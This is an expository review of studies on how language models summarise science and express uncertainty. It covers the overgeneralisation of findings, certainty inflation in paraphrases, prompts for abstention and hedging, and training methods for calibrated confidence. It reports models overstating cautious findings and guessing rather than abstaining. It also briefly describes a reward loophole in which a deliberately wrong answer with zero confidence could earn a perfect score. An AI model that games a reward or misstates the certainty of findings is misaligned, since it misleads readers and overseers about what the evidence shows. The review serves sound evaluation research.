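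Four of the ten models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Claude 2, were in wide use when the study began in January 2024. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six, which were newer, in March 2025. Developers have since released successors to all ten. The next table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts for which each newer model introduced a broad conclusion, under three prompts.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | "Step by step" prompt | Prompt to avoid inaccuracies |
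|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and recommend the models for summarising science. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker than this suggests. Broad conclusions appeared in 40 of its 100 summaries, compared with 20 of the original abstracts. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), so a larger sample might well have confirmed it.

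Newer models generally broadened conclusions more than older ones. With a plain request, Llama 2 raised the number of medical texts with broad conclusions by 31 per hundred and Llama 3.3 by 69. GPT-4 Turbo raised it by 30 and ChatGPT-4o by 45, but ChatGPT-4.5 raised it by only 21. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on raters' preferences caused the trend, but they did not test this.

A summary can broaden a finding and hedge it at the same time. One abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" after such operations. Because it added the hedge "suggests", counting hedges would make the summary look more cautious than the abstract. But the summary also dropped the 90 days and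 the osteoarthritis, and presented a past result as a general fact about the two drugs.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbots with the medical experts who summarise new research for other specialists in *NEJM Journal Watch*. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together produced 600 summaries of the same 100 clinical articles that the experts had summarised. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in a chatbot's summary as in an expert's.

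The paper's abstract describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. If 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, that ratio would put the chatbots' share at about 68%, a little more than twice as high. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* dropped the "nearly" and applied the figure to all 4,900 summaries. The paper's comparison also left out Claude, which had the lowest rates on abstracts, and its human writers were specialists. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse.

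Surprisingly, telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" raised the overall odds of a broad conclusion by 90% compared with a plain request. DeepSeek's rate of broad conclusions rose from 29% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a possible parallel with people who think of something more when they try not to. The prompt also did not mention scope, tense or caveats. A sentence can omit a study's time limit without being false, so a model could follow the instruction and still overgeneralise. That would explain why the prompt did not reduce broad conclusions, but not why it made them more common.

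### Paraphrases that change the certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied certainty more directly by asking five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings and to rewrite the same findings as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased and simplified 800 sentences from radiology reports. Paraphrasing a sentence rarely requires leaving anything out, so any change in certainty is hard to attribute to the need to shorten the text.

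One finding was about the happiness a birth brings. The table below shows it alongside an invented faithful paraphrase and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's paraphrase.

| Part of the claim | Original finding | Faithful paraphrase | Gemini's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | "If a birth is a positive life event" | Assuming that a birth is a happy event | "Considering birth as a positive life event" |
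| Subject | "the happiness response to having a child" | the lift in happiness that a child brings | "the happiness associated with parenthood" |
| Certainty | "may be strongest" | could be greatest | "is strongest" |
| Timing | "when the event is first experienced" | the first time | "during the first experience" |

The faithful version changes most of the words but keeps the "if" and the "may" at about their original strength. Gemini's version changes "may be" to "is", takes the condition for granted, and replaces a response to a birth with the happiness of parenthood in general. Restoring "may" would correct only the first of these changes.

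Belem and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to score the paraphrases. The model saw each original and its paraphrase labeled only "Text A" and "Text B", and rated which was more confident on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It rated each pair twice, in opposite orders. If both ratings favored the same text, the researchers used the weaker rating, and if the ratings conflicted, they treated the pair as unchanged. They counted any remaining difference, even a slight one, as a change in certainty.

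The 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly with one another (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge model's judgments correlated more strongly with the group's average (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34). In an earlier trial with a simpler three-way choice, the same model detected 99 of 100 deliberate reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. But it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so some of the changes in the main results are probably false alarms.

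| Model | Scientific paraphrases with changed certainty | News-style rewrites with changed certainty | Increases per decrease, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 |

Between 37.5% and 64% of paraphrases of scientific text changed the stated certainty. Belem and colleagues report that most models raise certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lower it. On scientific text, this held for three of the five models, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. The gap was smaller for paraphrases alone, of which an average of 26.7% across the five models became more certain and 23.9% less certain. For news-style rewrites, the figures were 39.7% and 24.6%. On radiology reports, the models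 changed certainty less often, but four of the five raised it at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it.

Most models raised the certainty of cautious findings more often than they lowered that of confident ones. Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific findings by how certain they sounded. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the findings in the most cautious quarter and lowered it for 20–50% in the most confident quarter. This imbalance can't be explained solely by very cautious sentences having more room to become firmer than to become more cautious, because the two quarters were the same size.

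Most of the changes were small. Counting only the judge's "clearly" verdicts lowers the share of news-style rewrites with changed certainty from 44–75% to 4–16%, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. An older scoring program that rates each sentence separately found changes in 25–36% of scientific paraphrases, and four of the five models leaned towards greater certainty on that measure too. The evidence that models tend to raise certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often they change it, because that rate depends on how small a difference counts.

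Small changes can add up when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, but in radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. One report's "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", which states as fact what the radiologist had only raised as a possibility.

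Larger models did not solve the problem. In news-style rewriting, the error rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 was more often too cautious, making 31.0% of findings more tentative and 15.1% more certain. Too much caution also misrepresents a source, and a reader who worries only about exaggeration would miss it. Belem and colleagues ran these tests between March and May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

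Longer texts are closer to what a researcher would give a chatbot. When the five smaller models paraphrased or summarised 500 abstracts from 2020, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match between the two versions. Increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, a much larger imbalance than with the shorter texts. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they had not checked the matching procedure against human judgements.

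An author who polishes an abstract with a chatbot may not notice such changes, because the new version can be more pleasant to read. In a small trial, 20 experts generally found passages more understandable and more exciting after language models had "improved" them (Miletić and Falk, 2026, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*).

It is still unclear why models make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound certain, which would fit with models cutting qualifiers to save words. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news-style rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised the certainty of about half. They also found no meaningful link between whether a model already agreed with a claim and whether it strengthened it. Models may have learned the habits of science journalism, or training on human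 preferences may have taught them to sound decisive, but neither explanation has been tested on paraphrases.

### How people compare

People also inflate scientific findings, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which around 30% of findings were stated more strongly in the media. They also ran their own judge on news reports that people had written about the same 397 findings. The judge marked certainty as changed in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the models' news-style rewrites. This is only a rough check, because the journalists may have had other information and different aims, but it suggests that the models were not simply reproducing the average journalist's habits.

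Researchers broaden their own results as well. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 108 of the 200 original abstracts contained a generic claim, a present-tense conclusion or a recommendation. A faithful summary would repeat these, including any that the evidence did not justify.

### Settings and instructions

Both studies varied the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is, and they reached opposite conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7, and they recommend temperature 0 for important summaries. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 made changes in certainty more common for every model, and that most of the additional changes were increases. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both may be right. In that case, temperature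 0 could make a model less likely to broaden a finding but more likely to change how certain it sounds. Many chatbot apps do not let users change the temperature.

Specific instructions worked better than Peters and Chin-Yee's general warning against inaccuracy. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". Together, the three instructions cut the share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and of news-style rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but only the third made the two about equally common.

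About four in ten paraphrases still differed from their source in certainty. These differences balance out across many paraphrases, but that does not help someone who needs a single one to be right. Belem and colleagues suggest showing models examples of faithful paraphrases, or having a second program compare each draft with the original and reject those that change its certainty. They have not yet tested either.

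## Prompt experiments: telling a chatbot when to answer, hedge or abstain

Telling a chatbot to answer only if it knows is the simplest way to discourage guessing, but it does not always work. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked an openly available model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only "if you know". In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. The differing dates are a clear sign of guessing, but a reader who saw only one of them could have taken it for a fact.

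Researchers have since tested more detailed instructions, some on when to abstain and others on how to word an uncertain answer. Both kinds change models' behavior, sometimes a great deal, but neither controls it precisely. Models told that errors will be penalized still answer too often, and a model's "probably" can mean different things in different subjects.

### Stating how errors will be scored

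In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether models guess less when they know how their answers will be scored. They used the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All four developers have since released newer models. Each model answered the questions first without a scoring rule and then with one. One rule gave half credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to deducting one point for an error. Other rules were equivalent to deducting 0, 3 or 9 points.

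They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the reply was the first answer; otherwise it was "I don't know".

The table shows the average score per question when a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.

| Model | Question alone | Rule stated | Consistency check | Rule and check |
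|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this one added instruction helped about as much as the check, which requires two answers and a comparison. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the check helped more, and combining it with the stated rule added only 0.02 or 0.03.

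With the question alone, GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly, so its score of 0.05 means that it got about 44% wrong. With the check, it got 42% right and about 14% wrong. The check therefore removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. The check works because a guess tends to change from one attempt to the next, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

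The instruction alone was not enough at higher stakes. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better replying "I don't know" to every question. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but still far too rarely.

Instructions can also make a cautious model guess. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when it saw no scoring rule, but just 1.5% when told that only correct answers earned credit. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of its earlier answers. The model had evidently been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, and a user who writes "always give your best answer" removes that caution.

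### Permission to say "I don't know"

Most users would write something simpler than a scoring rule, such as "say 'I don't know' if you are uncertain". In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with a longer prompt that tells the model to state its confidence, gives the points for each outcome (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), and lists principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The questions came from PopQA, a set of short questions about people and works, many of them obscure.

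| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question alone | 97% | 53.3% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question alone | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 32.5% |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question alone | 96% | 68.3% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% |
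| | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% |

The same short instruction made Llama refuse almost all the questions and Gemini refuse less than a third of them. A user who moves a saved instruction from one chatbot to another could therefore get very different results.

A model can lower its error rate by refusing more often, so Zong and colleagues also asked for a best guess after each refusal, which let them count the right answers the model had withheld. With the short instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. With I-CALM, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

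Whether the short instruction is too cautious, as Zong and colleagues believe, depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On the GPT-5 mini figures, both prompts score about 0.16 points per question if an error loses one point and abstaining earns nothing. If an error loses three points, the short instruction scores 0.03 and I-CALM −0.24. Someone checking references before publication might reasonably prefer the short instruction, with which the model answers 29% of the questions.

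Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method, which asks for a confidence score with every answer and discards the answers with the lowest scores. They report that when both methods answered the same number of questions, I-CALM improved the targeting of abstentions by an average of 28.7%. The gain was 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini, but I-CALM did 8% worse than the simpler method for GPT-5 mini.

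Removing parts of the prompt showed how each affected GPT-5 mini. Without the announced points, it answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25% and withheld many answers that it would have got right. Removing the principles had less effect, but it raised the share of wrong answers from 36% to 42%.

The models do not seem to calculate whether to answer from the points they are given. In one test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, so GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the share to 28.5%. But abstaining then earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer, so the model should never have answered, and it still answered about two-thirds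 of the questions it could get right.

An instruction that praises abstaining may work better than one that threatens a penalty, even when the two are mathematically equivalent. The evidence is mixed, since Kalai and colleagues saw similar results from both wordings in a small test with less extreme values.

### How current models handle questions they cannot answer

Newer models recall more facts and, in some cases, guess much less. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports results from a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusals. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with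 67, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves only about 9% unanswered or partly answered. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis publishes this share separately as the "hallucination rate". Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%. A model with a low rate usually declines when it can't answer correctly, but it may still answer few questions correctly.

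Which kind of model suits a scholar again depends on how serious an error is. A hypothetical model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would answer 2% of all questions wrongly and score 48, well below Claude Fable 5.2. If each error subtracted nine points instead of one, the hypothetical model would score 32 and Claude Fable 5.2 about −29.

The test suggests that choosing a different model can matter more than rewording the request. But it compares models, not instructions, so it does not measure how much a prompt could change either model's answers.

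### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Abstaining is a blunt tool for scholarly writing, where an uncertain claim is often worth including if the wording makes the uncertainty clear. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether instructions can produce faithful hedging. They measure it by comparing how decisive each statement sounds with how confident the model is in it:

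faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Internal confidence and decisiveness both run from 0 to 1. The researchers measured internal confidence by checking each statement against 20 repeated answers. To measure decisiveness, they used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings correlated fairly well with people's (about 0.67).

Suppose a chatbot says a painter was born in Lyon, and six of ten repeated answers also name Lyon. Its internal confidence is 0.6. "She was born in Lyon" sounds fully decisive, so the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.6. "She was probably born in Lyon" sounds less decisive. A sentence of this form has a score of 0.69 in one of the examples given to the judge, which would leave a gap of 0.09 and a faithfulness of 0.91.

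A model that is confident about nearly everything could score well by always sounding certain. To prevent this, Liu, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bands of internal confidence and give each band equal weight. A model whose answers fill all ten bands scores 0.5 if it always sounds certain.

Without instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models tested had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions. Many never hedged. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised scores by up to 0.2, and the wording of the request made little difference. Even with the best of four such requests for each model and question set, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62.

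MetaFaith, the method the paper is named after, draws on research on *metacognition*, people's awareness of their own thinking. A language model writes a set of instructions, and the chatbot receives one of them before the question. The most successful version describes the chatbot as very good at sensing its own confidence and lists example hedges with the probabilities they express. To find out which part mattered, Liu, Yona and colleagues also tested instructions without the claims about self-awareness. The table gives faithfulness on PopQA.

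| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging guidance only | Guidance and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Between half and three-quarters of the improvement came from the hedging guidance alone, and the rest came from telling the model that it has unusual insight into itself. Across all the question sets, MetaFaith raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over the simple request, and the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

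Three graduate students who work with language models then judged 120 examples, drawn from three models' answers to the same 40 questions. Each example paired a set of answers written under MetaFaith with a set written under the simple request, and the students did not know which was which. In 83% of cases they preferred MetaFaith as the more helpful, reliable and informative way of communicating the model's confidence. They agreed closely with one another (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the panel was small and made up of specialists, so other readers might choose differently.

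A model can score high on faithfulness without being able to tell its strong answers from its weak ones. Suppose it worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5. The gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would range from 0, when its confidence was 0.5, to 0.5, when its confidence was 0 or 1. If the answers filled all ten bands, the gap would average 0.25 and the model's faithfulness would be 0.75, as good as the best result in the table. MetaFaith's gains could therefore come partly from hedging every answer more, which would be much less useful to a reader than hedging the weak ones.

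### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A chatbot's hedges might still be useful if they were consistent. If a model used "probably" only when its confidence was 90%, readers could learn to interpret the word that way. Two studies have tested whether models use hedges this consistently.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models on seven question sets, covering subjects such as medicine, law and school mathematics. They measured how often answers with a given marker were right, and used that rate to predict accuracy on new questions. For example, if 80% of a model's "fairly certain" answers were right in one batch, they predicted that 80% of its "fairly certain" answers would be right in the next.

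Predictions based on a hedge's track record were off by 8 percentage points on average when the new questions came from the same set, and by 18 points when they came from a different one. The models' own percentages were off by 17 points. The track record was therefore more accurate than the models' percentages on similar questions, but not when the subject changed.

The main reason seems to be that models do not adjust their hedging enough to the difficulty of the questions. In question sets where a model got more answers right overall, the answers it marked "probably" were also right more often (the average correlation was 0.76). The ranking of markers by accuracy also changed between subjects, so a phrase that accompanied a model's better answers in one subject could accompany its worse ones in another.

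That study compared markers with correct answers, so a model could have failed even if its markers matched its confidence, because that confidence was itself inaccurate. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing markers with internal confidence in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. The pattern was similar. Averaged over the 13 models, the confidence behind a marker was off by about 12 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 20 points on questions from other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 8 to 12.

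The order of the markers was far more stable than in the earlier study when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, with correlations between question sets of around 0.7 or more for most models. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it did not change for the small Qwen3 1.7B. Many models apparently distinguish hedged answers from plain ones much more reliably than they distinguish "possibly" from "probably". A reader can take a hedge as a warning, but should be careful about reading much into which hedge the model chose.

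Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style metacognitive instruction on four models, and in all four the confidence levels behind different markers moved closer together. Their relative spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 on Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the worry that such instructions make models hedge more uniformly, but it does not settle the matter, because the people who rated MetaFaith's answers still found them more informative.

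### Instructions about style and length

Users are more likely to ask for a style than for calibrated hedges. Common requests such as "write academically" and "be concise" could change how certain an answer sounds. None of the experiments above compares these two requests with a neutral one, but Liu, Yona and colleagues added several style instructions, one at a time, to a simple request to hedge and measured faithfulness on three sets of factual questions.

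| Added instruction | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Be shy and bashful | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Invent a suitable persona and answer as that person | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Use filler words such as "uh" when unsure | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Follow four worked examples of reasoning about confidence | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The shy manner reduced faithfulness in two of these models and did not improve it in the third. One would expect this, since a shy speaker hedges whatever the evidence. Filler words belong to casual speech and would be out of place in a journal, yet they improved faithfulness, probably because the instruction tied them to the model's actual confidence. An academic tone could fail in the same way as shyness if the model hedges only for style, so the instruction has to tie hedges to confidence in any register.

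Liu and Cohan told every model to answer succinctly, so their study can't compare short answers with longer ones. The closest evidence comes from the paraphrasing experiments of Belem and colleagues, in which shorter outputs were more likely to sound certain. Asking for brevity may therefore remove qualifiers along with padding. Adding "but keep any qualifications" to the prompt would be a sensible precaution, but it is untested.

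### A sample instruction for a scholarly question

The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, leaves open how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a user who cares about the difference has to supply it. An instruction based on the experiments might read:

> Answer the question below for a literature review, in plain academic prose. For names, dates, figures and references, a correct answer earns full credit, "I don't know" earns 75% and a wrong answer earns nothing. For findings and interpretations, give the percentage probability that each claim is correct, and match your wording to it: "is" above 95%, "is probably" at about 70%, "may be" at about 50%. Name the study behind each claim and state what it measured and in whom. When you restate a study's conclusion, keep its degree of certainty.

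The instruction treats checkable details and interpretations differently because a guessed page number is useless to a scholar, while a tentative interpretation can be valuable. That division is a matter of judgement. The evidence for the other parts varies:

| Part | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for "I don't know" | A similar rule with half credit raised all four models' scores (Kalai and colleagues) | At 75% credit, the models still answered too often |
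| Percentages | Without a stated confidence, GPT-5 mini withheld too many right answers (Zong and colleagues) | Tested on answers containing a single fact |
| Hedges tied to percentages | Guidance on hedging made wording more faithful (Liu, Yona and colleagues) | The confidence behind a hedge shifts between subjects (Liu and Cohan) |
| Named studies and what they measured | Not tested in these experiments | A model without retrieval may invent a study |
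| Preserving a source's certainty | Together with two other instructions, it made changes of certainty less common (Belem and colleagues) | Many rewrites still changed it |
| Academic prose | Not tested in these experiments | May change only the register |

Nobody has tested this combination as a whole, and adding instructions does not necessarily help. Liu, Yona and colleagues found in early trials that combining several of their prompting strategies brought no benefit. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions with one short answer, such as a name or a date. A literature review contains dozens of linked claims, and a model may follow a rule about certainty in the first paragraph but stop applying it by the fifth.

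Users can also do the consistency check by hand, by asking the same question again in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and comparing the names, dates and figures in the two answers. Details that change are probably guesses, but those that stay the same still need checking against a source, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

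## Training experiments: teaching hedges and changing tone

Asking a question several times shows how stable a chatbot's answer is, but few users will do this for every claim. Further training can teach a model to hedge appropriately in its first answer. Developers mainly use two methods. In *fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

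Training changes the model itself, so it can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on particular tasks generally made models' stated confidence less accurate on a separate test of truthfulness. In one case, the average squared error of that confidence rose by 14.7 points.

### Teaching a model to hedge

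Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which makes training examples out of a model's own answers. For the question of who directed the film *Anything Else*, it might go as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times. Suppose nine answers name Woody Allen and one names somebody else.
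2. A second program compares each answer with the other nine. Each "Woody Allen" answer agrees with eight of them, which gives a confidence of 0.89. The odd one out agrees with none and gets 0.
3. A table converts confidence into one of nine phrases, based on research into how people interpret such words. "Certain" covers everything above 0.9, "very likely" 0.8 to 0.9, "possible" 0.4 to 0.55, and "impossible" anything up to 0.1.
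4. A language model works the phrase into the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*."
5. The original model is fine-tuned on all ten rewritten answers, including the odd one.

The odd answer stays in because the training is meant to change how the model words its answers, not how often it gives each one. Eikema and colleagues did this for 5,654 questions from PopQA, which Zong and colleagues also used, without anyone having to mark answers right or wrong. The table shows faithfulness on other PopQA questions, measured on the scale used for MetaFaith, where a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

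| Model | Question alone | Asked to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Training models to express uncertainty helped much more than asking for it, and the largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77). After training, that model's share of right answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. The original model had answered more accurately when asked to express uncertainty, and the trained model scored 3.0 to 6.6 points below that.

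Eikema and colleagues also scored accuracy leniently, counting an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it. "It is impossible that Smith was the director" would count as right if Smith was the director. This matters because the largest model marked 54% of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". In ordinary English, "impossible" implies a reason for ruling something out, but the model had only given scattered guesses, so "I don't know" would be more honest and more useful.

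A faithfully hedged answer can still be wrong. If nine of the ten answers had named the same wrong director, the model would have learned to say that this person was "very likely" the director.

The trained models' sentences are also repetitive, with one "It is likely that" after another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by separating confidence from wording. First, reinforcement learning teaches a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The model is rewarded mainly for scores that match its internal confidence, but also for correct answers and for scores that match its actual accuracy. A second model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the audience and style. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report that accuracy held up across ten tasks, and that human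 judges preferred these hedges to those of the strongest rival method in an average of 96% of comparisons.

This division suits scholarly writing because a developer could switch to an academic register without repeating the expensive training. However, the second stage uses a language model to rewrite sentences, and Belem and colleagues found that such rewriting often changes how certain a sentence sounds, so the finished wording would still need checking against the scores.

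### Rewarding accurate confidence

To make a model's confidence track the truth, and not just its own consistency, training needs questions with known answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and scored the two together:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the penalty forecasters use.

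Suppose the model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. If it claims 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. The average is highest when the model honestly states 60%.

In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average when the model states p. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer with an accurate confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. That would be a perfect score if the reward consisted of the squared term alone, a weakness that Damani and colleagues point out in earlier methods. Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic penalty, also common in forecasting, would fail too, because the honest 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average, less than the deliberate error.

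They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares the new reward with the usual one, which scores only correctness. Calibration error runs from 0 to 1, and the right-hand columns show average results on six other question sets.

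| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, plus a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| New reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, which is good evidence that training can achieve something instructions cannot. But the gain was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the calibration error was still large at 0.21. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

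In a similar experiment with mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned one version of a model on just 500 examples of well-written uncertainty analysis. This version ended up the best calibrated, but its accuracy on question sets outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version that skipped this step. They suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of the model's knowledge.

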